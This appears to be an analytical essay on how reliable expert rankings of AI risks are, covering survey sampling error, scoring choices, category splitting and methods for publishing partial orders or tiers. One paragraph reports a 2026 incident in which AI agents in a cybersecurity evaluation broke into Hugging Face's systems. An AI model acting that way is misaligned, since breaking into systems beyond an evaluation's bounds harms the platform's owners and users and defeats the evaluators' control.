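The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, asks business leaders, academics, officials and others every year to rate the severity of a list of global risks on a scale from 1 to 7. They rate each risk over two years and over ten. Its list includes "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" as a single item. The last three reports ranked it as follows:

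| Report | Place over two years | Place over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | 30th | 5th |

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2025* (2025) gives the two-year places for 2024 and 2025, and its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) gives the latest places. AI has moved by no more than two places in either column, but its places in the two columns differ by 25 in 2026.

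The 2026 report ranked AI 30th among short-term risks and fifth among long-term risks because respondents worried more about it over the next ten years than over the next two. The Nightly's *Tariffs and AI’s downside pose top global risks for business* presents this difference as a change over time, saying that AI rose from 30th "as of last year" to fifth. AI had actually risen one place on each list since the year before.

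An item can rise by one place because different people answered the survey, even if nobody changed their mind. The 2025 report drew on just over 900 respondents, according to IISD's *Environmental Risks Dominate Ten-Year Horizon*, and the 2026 report on more than 1,300. Using only the answers of people who responded in both years would remove this problem, although they may not be typical of the other respondents.

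The survey questions also change between reports. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) notes that "adverse tech advances" ranked eighth in 2022 for the ten-year outlook. That category is broader than AI, so a rise from eighth to fifth compares two different items. The Forum's *Appendix B* for the 2025 report lists other changes, including the merging of terrorism into armed conflict. Merging two risks can move every risk below them up a place. The 2026 report kept the same 33 risks and renamed only one, from "cyber espionage and warfare" to "cyber insecurity", so the last two reports are the easiest to compare.

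Scores can help show whether an item fell in rank because its own score fell or because other items overtook it. Most environmental risks fell in the two-year ranking for 2026, and the Forum adds that respondents also gave all of them lower severity scores than the previous year's respondents had. The key findings don't give the same comparison for AI.

In a separate question, respondents picked the one risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. AI entered the top ten in eighth place, with 4% of the votes. With 1,300 respondents, a 4% share has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Cyber insecurity came ninth with 3%, and the gap between them is only about 1.4 times the standard error of that gap.

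### No second panel for AI risks

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated a ranking of AI risks by asking a new panel the same questions. The Forum's survey comes closest, but it compares AI with inflation, pollution and war rather than AI risks with one another. The Delphi study used the same experts in all three rounds, and the survey of research areas has run only once. The rate of reversals in either list therefore has to be calculated, as in the earlier estimate that two or three of the ten pairs in the Delphi study's top five would reverse.

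Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could easily run a partial test by splitting the experts into two random halves, ranking the risks separately in each and counting the pairs that change order. Half-size panels have larger errors, so this would overstate how many pairs would change order between two full panels from the same pool. But it would also miss the effects of anything both halves share, such as how the researchers recruited them and the month they answered.

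### How a ranking ages

The survey of research areas closed in March 2025 and the Delphi study in November 2025, so neither panel could take into account an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR reported on the incident in August.

An event like this may not affect every item equally. Of the categories in the Delphi study, the break-in fits dangerous capabilities, which include unintended harm, better than weapons and cyberattacks, and only half a percentage point separates the two. The break-in might also lead researchers to rate oversight of LLM-agents as more important, or as less tractable if they concluded that agents are harder to contain than they had thought, so its promise score could rise or fall.

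Changes of opinion add noise to a ranking on top of chance error. Suppose that the average probability of catastrophe for each risk has drifted independently by about 3 percentage points, up or down, since November 2025. The chance that dangerous capabilities still belongs above power centralization would fall from 81% to 72%, and the chance that it belongs above false information would fall from over 99% to about 95%. The 3-point figure is invented, and only a repeat survey could measure the actual drift. A larger original panel would have reduced the chance error but not the drift.

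The questions also go out of date. Delphi experts estimated the probability of catastrophe by 2030, and that period gets shorter every year. If the risk were constant over five years, a 21.5% probability at the start would fall to 17.6% after one year without a catastrophe, and a 12.8% probability would fall to 10.4%. The order would stay the same. But if experts expected one risk to arise mainly in 2029 and another mainly in 2026, getting through 2026 without a catastrophe would lower the second probability much more than the first, which could change the order. O'Brien's team asked what an extra $10 million could achieve over two years, and most of the two years after their survey have now passed.

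People who act on a ranking can make it go out of date sooner. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter describe how a school with good results attracts more applicants and can then select among them, so its later results reflect a different intake. Research funding could have the opposite effect. If several foundations followed the survey and funded the same highly ranked areas, the next $10 million would probably achieve less there than the experts had estimated, and an area further down the list might become the better choice.

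## What sources of error do the published intervals leave out?

The Delphi study's 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, comes from resampling the experts' answers. Each resample changes the mix of experts but keeps the same question, definition of a catastrophe, list of 24 categories and recruitment method, so the interval measures only the error from who happened to answer.

A larger panel reduces only the sampling error. Let s be the standard error from sampling and d the typical shift that a different but equally reasonable survey design would cause. If the two are independent, the total uncertainty is √(s² + d²). If both are 3 percentage points, the total is 4.2. Four times as many experts would halve s but reduce the total only to 3.4. Nobody seems to have measured d for a ranking of AI risks, but the two surveys contain enough detail to show which design choices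 change the order.

### Criterion and scenario

Overreliance on AI, meaning that people trust or depend on AI systems more than they should, ranked 20th by severity in the Delphi study but 8th when the whole panel picked up to three top concerns each. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may come to mind too easily, or that experts care about harms the severity scale doesn't capture. If the second explanation is right, both rankings are correct but measure different things. The rankings are hard to compare, however, because only experts in the field rated severity, while all 272 panel members could pick concerns.

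Even a single set of answers can give different rankings, depending on the measure used. False information ranks fifth by mean severity but seventh at best by probability of catastrophe. Its 12.8% probability is below those of the other four risks in the headline table, and also below those of AI misalignment (systems that pursue goals in conflict with people's), at about 17%, and governance failure, at about 14%. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, the project's interactive page, lets readers sort the risks by either measure and shows how much mitigations would change each risk.

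Whether AI ranks above nuclear weapons also depends on which outcome is being ranked. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) for 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction.

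Changing the scenario also changes the Delphi list. With pragmatic mitigations, the probability of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls from about 17% to 7%. Five risks stay above 10%, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), which are not in the headline table. Mean severity falls by 0.36 to 0.53 points, depending on the risk. The top five are only 0.05 points apart, so a difference of 0.17 in the reductions is enough to reorder them.

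The mitigations scenario is also vague. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short on purpose and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. Any such differences widen the intervals, but the intervals don't show how far the averages would move if the question named a particular policy. Conditions can change such forecasts a lot. In a later Forecasting Research Institute exercise on AI and biological risk, the median expert estimated the annual risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities.

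### What counts as a catastrophe?

The Delphi experts read the severity scale differently. The scale's threshold for a catastrophe is $100 billion, but several experts wrote that AI-assisted scams or cyberattacks already exceed the catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, so they were apparently adding up losses over the five years. On that reading, a catastrophe from fraud by 2030 is close to certain, while someone who thinks of a catastrophe as one enormous event would give it a low probability.

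Another expert pointed out that a million software engineers who each lost a year's salary of $100,000 would also reach the threshold, even if society as a whole were flourishing. Adding up gross losses this way gives more weight to gradual, widespread harms than to sudden disasters, so it can raise a risk's rank as well as its score.

The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot with six experts because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. The lower threshold would have raised the ratings of risks that cause steady financial losses, but would have hardly changed the ratings of risks that experts judge by deaths. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line.

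### Multiplying ratings

O'Brien's respondents chose from five phrases, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers coded these as 1 to 5 to calculate the promise score. Coding them as 0 to 4 would be just as legitimate, and has the advantage that an area everyone considered useless would score zero, however tractable it was.

If I and T are the means on the original coding, the new score is

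(I − 1)(T − 1) = I·T − (I + T) + 1

The new coding therefore subtracts the sum of the two means, which is larger for uneven pairs than for even pairs with the same product. This reverses two neighbouring areas in the results of O'Brien and colleagues:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score, coded 1 to 5 | Score, coded 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 | 7.14 |
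| Output-based adversarial training | 3.80 | 3.60 | 13.68 | 7.28 |

The two areas were already nearly tied, and chance error could also reverse their order. The new coding has a modest effect on the list as a whole. The first eleven areas keep their ranks, and access control, which is important but hard to make progress on, drops from 44th to 48th.

Uneven spacing between the numbers assigned to survey answers can reverse a ranking. The answers are ordered, but nothing in the survey makes the step from "neutral" to "agree" equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Suppose four raters give one area 4, 4, 4 and 4, and another area 5, 5, 3 and 2. The first area has the higher average, 4.00 against 3.75. If each level instead counts for twice as much as the one below (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16), the second area leads by 9.5 to 8.0. Someone who hopes to fund a rare breakthrough might well prefer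 that coding.

Agreement is also a poor measure of how large a reduction in risk researchers expect. Two researchers could both strongly agree that work in an area would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, even if one is sure it would cut the risk by a fifth and the other is sure it would cut it by nine-tenths.

The Delphi study's mean severity has a similar problem, because its levels are equally spaced from 1 to 5 while the harms they describe are not. The financial upper limits of the first four levels are $10,000, $1 million, $100 million and $10 billion. Suppose risk A is certain to be severe, and risk B has a 70% chance of being substantial and a 30% chance of being catastrophic. A has a mean severity of 4.0 and B has 3.6, but A costs at most $10 billion, while B has an expected cost of at least $30 billion (30% of $100 billion). Mean severity behaves more like the logarithm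 of the damage than the damage itself, so it gives rare, enormous losses less weight than expected cost does.

### Risk matrices

Companies and public agencies often rank risks with a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a rating such as low, medium or high to each combination of probability and impact levels. The risk analyst Tony Cox showed in 2008 that a matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher, and can do so often enough that choosing at random would be better.

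A two-by-two risk matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose probability and impact both run from 0 to 1, with a dividing line at 0.5 on each scale. A risk is rated low if both values are below the line, high if both are above it, and medium otherwise. Its true size is probability times impact. A risk with a probability of 0.9 and an impact of 0.1 has a size of 0.09 and is rated medium. A risk with 0.4 on both scales is larger, at 0.16, but is rated low.

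How often such mistakes happen depends on how probability and impact are related:

- **Independent.** If both are spread evenly over their scales, a random medium risk is smaller than a random low risk about 17% of the time.
- **Negatively correlated.** Suppose likelier risks are always milder, so that probability and impact add up to 0.75. Low risks then have both values between 0.25 and 0.5, and sizes between 0.125 and 0.141. All medium risks are smaller than 0.125, so the matrix gets every pair of a medium and a low risk wrong. A coin toss would get half of them right.
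- **Positively correlated.** If probability and impact are always equal, every risk is either low or high, and every high risk is larger than every low one.

According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), Cox's argument that risk matrices produce ranking errors starts from the case where frequency and severity are independent. The blog also explains that a random ranking beats the matrix when the two are negatively correlated. In a passage reproduced by Wolters Kluwer, Cox says that matrices can be very useful when the correlation is positive, but that a negative correlation "may be common in practice". *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) adds that the coarse levels in a matrix make the correlation hard to detect, let alone correct for.

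Neither of the two AI surveys uses a matrix, but O'Brien's team also multiplied two ratings, so the correlation between those ratings matters. Mean importance and mean tractability have a correlation of about 0.5 across the 76 ranked areas, which is reassuring for the list as a whole. The exceptions are mostly in computer security. Access control, supply chain integrity and the protection of model weights were rated high on importance but fairly low on tractability, so their ranks depend heavily on how the two ratings are combined.

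### Testing the weights

Multiplying importance by tractability gives them equal influence, which is also a choice. People who compile indices, such as rankings of countries by quality of life, can test a choice like this by recalculating the ranking with many sets of weights and recording how far each item moves. The table shows this test for three research areas, using a weighted average of the two ratings instead of the promise score. An equals sign marks a tie.

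| Research area | Place by promise score | Importance counts for 25% | Importance counts for 50% | Importance counts for 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Access control and interface hardening | 44th | 59th= | 36th= | 15th= |
| Retrieval-augmented pre-training | 66th | 48th | 63rd | 71st |

The top area stays first as long as importance gets more than 20% of the weight. Access control moves by 44 places as the weights change, far more than it did when the answers were recoded. Adding raters wouldn't settle its rank, because the weights depend on the reader's situation. A government that can spend $200 million over ten years, rather than $10 million over two, has good reason to give the tractability answers less weight.

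Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers scored higher than evaluations for cyber abilities on both importance (4.67 to 4.50) and tractability (4.33 to 4.25), so no choice of weights for the two questions can reverse their order. The order still depends on chance, though, because only three or four people rated each area.

### Splitting and merging categories

A ranking depends on where its compilers divide one item from another, as Granger Morgan and colleagues pointed out in 2000 about government agencies' hazard rankings. A risk usually ranks lower when it is split into two items and higher when it is merged with another.

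In the Delphi study, "weapons and cyberattacks" covers both state programmes for autonomous weapons and individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools. Splitting this category, which has a 21.0% probability of catastrophe, into two equally likely and independent risks would give each a probability of about 11%, below the 12.8% for false information.

They could also have merged the weapons category with dangerous capabilities, since the two overlap. The probability of the merged risk would be between 21.5%, if every catastrophe from weapons also counted as one from dangerous capabilities, and 42.5%, if none did. If the two were independent, it would be 38%. In all three cases, the merged risk would rank above the other three in the headline table.

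This arithmetic assumes that experts would answer consistently under either set of categories. They may not, because a detailed list can bring to mind dangers that a broad heading doesn't.

The choice of categories also affects which risks rank as the experts' top concerns, because similar risks split the vote. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, while 22.1% chose disinformation and influence and 21.6% chose loss of consensus reality (the breakdown of agreement on basic facts). Combined, the last two would rank first unless at least 78% of the experts who chose loss of consensus reality also chose disinformation.

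The Delphi catalogue also puts causes and outcomes on the same list. One expert gave governance failure a 40% probability of catastrophe because it leads directly to other harms, including racing between developers and unsafe releases. Another raised their ratings for competitive dynamics after deciding that many severe scenarios begin with it. The probability assigned to a cause can therefore include every harm it contributes to. For example, a catastrophic AI-assisted attack that resulted from a reckless race could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

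The totals suggest that the risk categories could overlap substantially. Eighteen risks have a probability of at least 10% and the other six at least 5%, so on average the experts expected at least 2.1 of the 24 categories to produce a catastrophe by 2030. The number of separate events could be much smaller. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the probability that at least one catastrophe would happen, and they note that the outcomes are likely to be correlated.

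In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, three of the top five areas are tests for dangerous abilities. If the researchers had treated these as one area and pooled the ratings, the combined area would have ranked second with a score of 19.8. Detecting hidden abilities and testing systems of several AI agents would then have entered the top five.

### Who rates what

Experts in both surveys rated mainly their own fields, so differences between panels can distort the order. Suppose two engineers score how badly a town's bridges need repair. Anna gives Mill Bridge 4 and Station Bridge 3, and Ben gives Station Bridge 5 and Harbour Bridge 4. All three bridges average 4. But Anna thinks Mill needs repair more than Station, and Ben thinks Station needs it more than Harbour, so the evidence favours the order Mill, Station, Harbour. The averages hide this order because Ben gives higher marks than Anna.

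Statisticians can correct for this with a model in which each rating is the sum of three parts:

rating = item's level + rater's general level + chance error

The model works only if enough people rated more than one item, as Anna and Ben did, with Station Bridge linking their ratings. Many experts in both surveys rated several items, so organisers could fit the model to the individual answers. But it wouldn't remove the effect of a worry that people have only about their own field. Measuring that effect would require specialists and non-specialists to rate the same risk.

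Researchers may also have a stake in the result. O'Brien's team told respondents that their answers would help inform funding priorities, and many of them were judging whether $10 million for their own field would be well spent. Self-interest didn't produce high scores everywhere, since the few people who rated the mathematical theory of deep learning put much of it at the bottom. But if researchers in some fields promote their work more than others do, the ranking will favour those fields.

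Bootstrapping also treats the people who answered as a random sample of the experts who could have answered. Saeri's team could track 826 of its invitations, and 163 of those experts (20%) completed the survey. People who are more worried about AI may be more likely to answer. Suppose the 20% who answered put the probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% and the other 80% would have put it at 15%. The average for everyone invited would be 16.3%, just outside the published interval. The 15% is invented, but an interval calculated from the answers alone can't rule it out.

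Of the experts whose region is known, 79% were from Europe or North America. The researchers suggest reweighting future samples to make them more representative. Reweighting would help with recorded characteristics, such as region, but not with unrecorded ones, such as how worried the experts already were.

### Are the probabilities too high?

Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. We can't yet check the Delphi experts' probabilities against a record of outcomes, but they are far higher than those from forecasting tournaments. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Their own estimate for dangerous capabilities is 21.5%, at least 60 times as high.

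Much of this gap may come from different definitions of catastrophe. The XPT defined it as the death of more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, while the Delphi study's threshold was 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The researchers say that their estimates agree with those on forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. This gives some support to the overall level of risk but not to the ranking, because the highest probability in the headline table is only 1.7 times the lowest.

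Experts and superforecasters also disagree when they answer the same question. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists in the XPT were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, did little to change either group's views.

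It isn't clear whether to believe the superforecasters or the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that the two groups were almost equally accurate on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. Accuracy on these short-range questions also had no significant correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so it gives little reason to prefer either the high estimates or the low ones.

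### Does a shared bias cancel?

A defender of the Delphi ranking could accept that the probabilities are too high but argue that this doesn't affect the order. If everyone exaggerates every risk, the exaggeration should cancel when we compare two risks.

That is true if the bias is the same for every risk. For any two items,

observed gap = true gap + (bias of the first − bias of the second) + chance error

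Bias in the estimates can change the ranking only if it is larger for some items than for others. Adding 10 points to every probability leaves the gaps between them unchanged, and multiplying every probability by three widens the gaps but keeps the order.

In the XPT, the difference between experts and superforecasters varied a great deal by subject. The superforecasters' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% for AI and 4% for nuclear weapons. Specialists in each field gave 12% for AI and 8% for nuclear weapons. The specialists' figure was therefore 5.6 times as high for AI but only twice as high for nuclear weapons, and the two groups put these risks in opposite orders. For natural pathogens, the specialists were slightly less worried, with a median of 0.85% against 1%, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

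Whichever group is closer to the truth, at least one must be biased by different amounts on different subjects. The questions with known outcomes also suggest that bias varies by subject. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved, and experts had given 24.6%. But both groups were too optimistic about green technology, such as the cost of producing hydrogen with renewable electricity. A general tendency to expect too much or too little from technology would have pushed the AI and green technology forecasts in the same direction.

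These comparisons are between AI and other subjects, but all 24 Delphi risks involve AI, so the biases in their estimates are probably more alike. If the experts underestimated how fast AI would improve, for example, they may have underestimated many of the risks together. But some of the risks still have less evidence to base an estimate on than others. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about dangerous capabilities, misalignment and power centralization, which have no historical rates to go by, than about some risks with a track record, such as cybercrime.

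The experts may have exaggerated speculative risks more than familiar ones. They gave dangerous capabilities a probability of 21.5% and false information 12.8%, so the true order would be reversed if they inflated the first by a factor at least 1.7 times as large as the second. In the XPT, the specialists' excess over the superforecasters was 2.8 times as large for AI as for nuclear weapons. A factor of 1.7 between two AI risks is therefore possible, though no one has shown that it exists.

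The bias could also go the other way. Saeri and colleagues think experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching the catastrophic threshold than a slow social change doing so. That would inflate estimates for weapons and cyberattacks relative to those for inequality, regardless of which risks are more speculative.

A reader who can't tell which way the bias goes can still allow for it. If the difference in bias between two risks has a typical size of b and is equally likely to favour either one, the standard error of the gap between them grows from s to √(s² + b²). If b is 5 points, the chance that dangerous capabilities belongs above false information falls from over 99% to about 93%, and the chance that it belongs above power centralization falls from 81% to 71%. The 5 points are a guess, but using the published intervals alone assumes that b is zero.

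## Which orderings can be defended?

Of the ten pairs among the Delphi study's top five risks, two have an order that is at least 95% likely to be right. Dangerous capabilities belongs above false information, and so does weapons and cyberattacks. These two rankings form a partial order.

### Three standards for the same ten pairs

The number of pairs whose order can be defended depends on how sure a publisher wants to be. The table below uses the pairwise probabilities from earlier, which assume normal, independent errors and a flat prior.

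| Standard | Lead needed, in standard errors of the difference | Pairs placed | Expected number in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | none | 10 | 1.7 |
| Each pair at least 80% likely to be right | 0.84 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Each pair at least 95% likely to be right | 1.64 | 2 | 0.02 |
| At most a 5% chance of any error in the ten pairs (Bonferroni) | 2.81 | 0 | 0 |

At the 80% threshold, dangerous capabilities and weapons both rank above competitive dynamics and false information, and power centralization and competitive dynamics both rank above false information. The seventh pair, dangerous capabilities above power centralization, only just qualifies, with a probability of 81%. That probability falls slightly below 80% if we calculate each standard error from the side of the interval nearer the other estimate.

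Statements that pass the 80% or 95% standard never contradict one another. If A is clearly above B and B is clearly above C, then A is clearly above C. The gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps, and its standard error is at most the sum of their standard errors.

The 80% standard suits a funder who makes many such choices and can accept some mistakes. Using it means treating a wrong order as four times as bad as a right order is good. The 95% standard suits someone who picked the pair in advance, such as a ministry that already runs one team on AI-assisted attacks and another on false information.

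The Bonferroni standard suits a published list because readers will look for the largest gap. If the five risks were truly equal and equally well measured, nearly half of all surveys would produce at least one pair that passed the 95% standard. The largest gap in the Delphi data, between dangerous capabilities and false information, is 2.58 standard errors, which is less than the 2.81 that Bonferroni requires. The pair would narrowly pass a one-sided version of the test, which requires 2.576, but nobody specified the expected order of every pair beforehand, as that version requires.

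These counts also depend on the flat prior. Under the more cautious prior described earlier, in which true gaps are typically about one standard error, four pairs would pass at 80% instead of seven. Only the ranking of dangerous capabilities above false information would pass at 95%.

### Looking for the best item only

Many readers only want to know which item ranks first. Statisticians have worked on this problem since about 1950 and have two classic answers, which Gupta and Panchapakesan compare in *On Multiple Decision (Subset Selection) Procedures* (1971).

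Shanti Gupta's own answer, from 1956, is subset selection. It keeps every item whose score is within a distance d of the top score and drops the rest. The subset contains the truly best item with at least a chosen probability P*, whatever the true values are. With k items and equal, independent, normal errors, d (in standard errors of one score) solves

∫ Φ(u + d)^(k−1) φ(u) du = P*

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The best item drops out only if some other item's luck beats its own by more than d plus its true lead. This is most likely when there is no lead at all, so the formula assumes that all the items are equal. For a P* of 95%, d is 2.33 with two items, 3.06 with five and about 3.79 with 24.

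If the top five risks were the whole list, subset selection would exclude any risk that trailed the leader by more than about 2.2 standard errors of the difference. (This is the threshold of 3.06 standard errors of one score, divided by √2.) False information trails dangerous capabilities by 2.58, or by 2.43 if we allow for its lopsided interval, so it drops out and the other four stay. Subset selection can exclude it even though the Bonferroni standard can't order any pair, because testing whether a risk could be first takes four one-sided comparisons, while comparing every pair takes ten two-sided ones.

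Across the full list of 24 risks, the threshold rises to about 2.7, and false information remains a candidate for the risk most likely to end in catastrophe. AI misalignment and governance failure, at about 17% and 14%, would almost certainly remain candidates too, so at least seven risks could be the most likely.

The size of the subset shows how well the data separate the items. If all 24 risks were truly equal, the rule would keep 95% of them on average, or about 23.

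Robert Bechhofer's 1954 method always selects a single winner. In its simplest form, as Milton and Rizvi describe it, the researcher takes samples of a fixed size and selects the item with the highest score. The samples must be large enough that this choice is right with probability P* whenever the best item leads the second by a set margin. Smaller leads fall in the "indifference zone", where the researcher doesn't mind which of the leading items wins.

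The same values of d apply. In the hardest case, every other item now trails the best by exactly the margin, and the best item loses only if another item's random error exceeds its own by at least that margin. So the margin must be at least d times the standard error of one score. The top five Delphi risks have standard errors of about 2.75 points. If the other 19 are similar, the survey is guaranteed to identify the most likely catastrophe 95% of the time only if that risk truly leads by 10 points or more. For the same guarantee with a lead of 3 points, Saeri's team would have needed about 12 times as many experts.

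This guarantee is useful for planning a survey but is of little use for interpreting a finished one, since nobody knows the true lead. Choosing the top scorer can still be sensible without a guarantee. Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, recall a result that Bahadur proved in 1950. If all the scores are equally precise and the aim is to pick an item as close to the best as possible, no rule that treats the items alike does better than picking the top scorer. Testing first for a significant difference, and spreading the choice over several items if the test finds none, does worse.

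### A list of leaders with a known error rate

A subset that must contain the best item can also include many items that don't belong there. Gu and Koenker's method limits these wrong inclusions instead. It first uses all the scores to estimate how the true values are spread. It then calculates each item's probability of truly belonging to a leading group, such as the top tenth. It selects items from the highest probability down until the list reaches a set size or the expected share of wrong inclusions reaches a set limit.

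Suppose four research areas have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% of belonging to the leading group. If a publisher lists the first three, the expected share of wrong inclusions is (5% + 10% + 20%)/3, or about 12%. Adding the fourth raises it to about 19%. A publisher who limits this share to 15% would therefore list three areas. The limit applies to the list as a whole, so the third area still has a 20% chance of not belonging.

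Gu and Koenker are pessimistic about how well any such method can work. If true quality follows a normal distribution and the measurement error is about as large as the true differences, then even a rule that uses the exact distribution may give only about even odds that an item selected for the top tenth belongs there. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues is close to that case, since chance error accounts for about half of the variance in the areas' mean importance on the earlier estimate. The top tenth of 76 areas is about eight, so a list of eight chosen for importance would probably contain about four that don't belong, even with the best selection method.

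### Grades that weigh errors against silence

Kline, Rose and Walters (2024), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, treat ranking as a series of bets on pairs. Placing a pair correctly earns λ, a number between 0 and 1. Placing it wrongly costs 1, and calling it a tie costs nothing. Over a list of n items, the loss is

L = (pairs in the wrong order − λ × pairs in the right order) ÷ (n(n−1)/2)

For a single pair with probability π of being in the right order, the expected gain from placing it is λπ − (1 − π). This is positive only if

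π > 1/(1 + λ)

At λ = 1, the rule ranks every pair, however close. At 0.25, the value Kline and colleagues chose, it requires 80% confidence to rank a pair, and at 1/19 it requires 95%.

The choice of λ can also depend on the audience. Suppose a share q of readers know enough to choose correctly between two tied items, while the others guess. Publishing an order helps only the guessers if it is right but misleads everyone if it is wrong, so it is worth publishing only if the probability that it is right exceeds (1 + q)/2. An 80% standard fits an audience in which 60% are well informed, and a 95% standard fits one in which 90% are. A list for specialists should therefore meet a higher standard than one for the public.

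Kline and colleagues applied the method to racial discrimination by large American employers. In an earlier experiment, they had sent about 84,000 fictitious applications to 11,000 entry-level jobs at 108 companies, randomly giving the applicants distinctively white or distinctively Black names, and recorded which ones the employers contacted within 30 days. The typical company favoured white names by about 10%, but the average standard error for a company was also about 10 percentage points. The researchers graded the 97 companies with enough data:

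| | Three grades | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all pairs placed | 28% | 100% |
| Share of all pairs in the wrong order | 3.9% | 27% |
| Rank correlation with the true order | 0.21 | 0.46 |

Two companies received the worst grade, 14 the best and the other 81 the middle one. The estimated gap in contact rates averaged 24% for the worst grade and 3% for the best.

According to *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), a plain-language summary from BFI, a research institute at the University of Chicago, these grades give misleading information less than 4% of the time. That figure counts all 4,656 pairs, including the 72% that are tied and so can't be in the wrong order. Among pairs of companies with different grades, about 14% are in the wrong order, which is half the error rate of the full ranking. Between the best and worst grades, the error rate is under 1%.

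When Kline and colleagues took account of each company's industry, their method ranked more pairs of companies and got a smaller share of them wrong. It produced four grades, which ranked 57% of pairs, with about 10% of those wrong. But a company's industry can outweigh its own record. Disney's estimate showed a preference for Black applicants, with a large standard error, and its grade went from middling to worst because the researchers classed its jobs as retail, where discrimination was high. If someone graded O'Brien's survey by category, the category would similarly affect the grades of research areas with few ratings.

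The researchers also tested the method on a case where they knew something about the right answer. They graded the 76 first names in the experiment by how often employers made contact, without using the race that each name signalled. The method produced two grades, with distinctively white names making up 35 of the 53 in the upper grade and only 3 of the 23 in the lower one. So grades can reflect a real division in noisy data, but this one depended on the threshold, because requiring confidence above about 85% would have put all 76 names in the same grade.

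### Where should one tier end?

Publishers who replace ranks with tiers still have to separate neighbouring risks. Suppose a publisher called every risk above 17% "very high" and every risk below it "high". Power centralization, at 18.0%, would be in the upper tier and competitive dynamics, at 16.6%, in the lower one, though their order has only a 63% chance of being right. Tiers of a fixed size have the same weakness. When Kline and colleagues divided their ranking of employers into quarters or tenths, they reduced the errors somewhat but lost too much information.

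Putting items in the same tier whenever the data can't separate them doesn't work, because A can overlap with B, and B with C, without A overlapping with C. By the 80% standard, the data can't separate weapons and cyberattacks from power centralization (75%), or power centralization from competitive dynamics (63%). But they can separate weapons and cyberattacks from competitive dynamics (86%), so no set of tiers is consistent with all three results.

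A publisher therefore needs a rule for deciding which results to give up, and should choose it before seeing the scores. Rising provides a strict rule that works up from the bottom of the list and starts a new tier only where all the remaining intervals lie wholly above all the intervals so far. If every interval contains its true value, every item in a higher tier truly belongs above every item in a lower tier. But one poorly measured item can keep a long list in a single tier. In O'Brien's survey, the interval for verifiable AI architectures runs from 8.2 to 17.9, so the rule could not start a new tier anywhere between those scores. The top five Delphi risks, whose intervals all overlap, would form one tier.

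Kline and colleagues' rule is more forgiving. It searches all possible sets of grades for the one with the lowest expected loss, and accepts some doubtful placements if they allow enough good ones. With λ at 0.25, it would sort the top five Delphi risks into three tiers:

- dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks
- power centralization and competitive dynamics
- false information

These tiers order eight of the ten pairs, and about one of the eight is probably in the wrong order. One of them, weapons above power centralization, is less than 80% likely to be right but follows from the tier placements. At the 95% standard, the same rule would put all five risks in one tier, because moving false information down would also place it below power centralization and competitive dynamics, orderings that are only 90% and 87% likely to be right. A single tier would lose the two orderings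 that do meet the 95% standard, which a partial order keeps.

A partial order is more accurate than tiers, and readers can use it to check a particular pair directly. Tiers are simpler and easier to remember and act on, but two items on either side of a boundary may be practically tied, and the publisher has to make that clear.

### Is that enough to be useful?

A funder could reasonably complain that this caution leaves very little to act on. They would want to learn more from a survey of 272 experts than that false information is probably not the likeliest catastrophe.

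It is often possible to show that some items don't belong at the top of a ranking, and this is often all a decision requires. In the PISA tests, the method that Chetverikov and colleagues describe ruled out 25 of the 37 countries from the top five. An education ministry looking for systems to copy could drop those 25 without knowing the order of the other 12. But PISA scores are precise. O'Brien's survey is a harder test of this approach because many of its areas had only three or four raters.

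With so few ratings, an area's own standard deviation is almost useless. An ordinary 95% interval based on three ratings must extend 4.3 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. The table therefore uses the earlier shared variance of 1.2 for both importance and tractability. It compares three leading areas with the lowest-ranked area, a branch of deep learning theory with a promise score of 4.67.

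| Leading area | Place | Importance ratings | Lead over last place (points) | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
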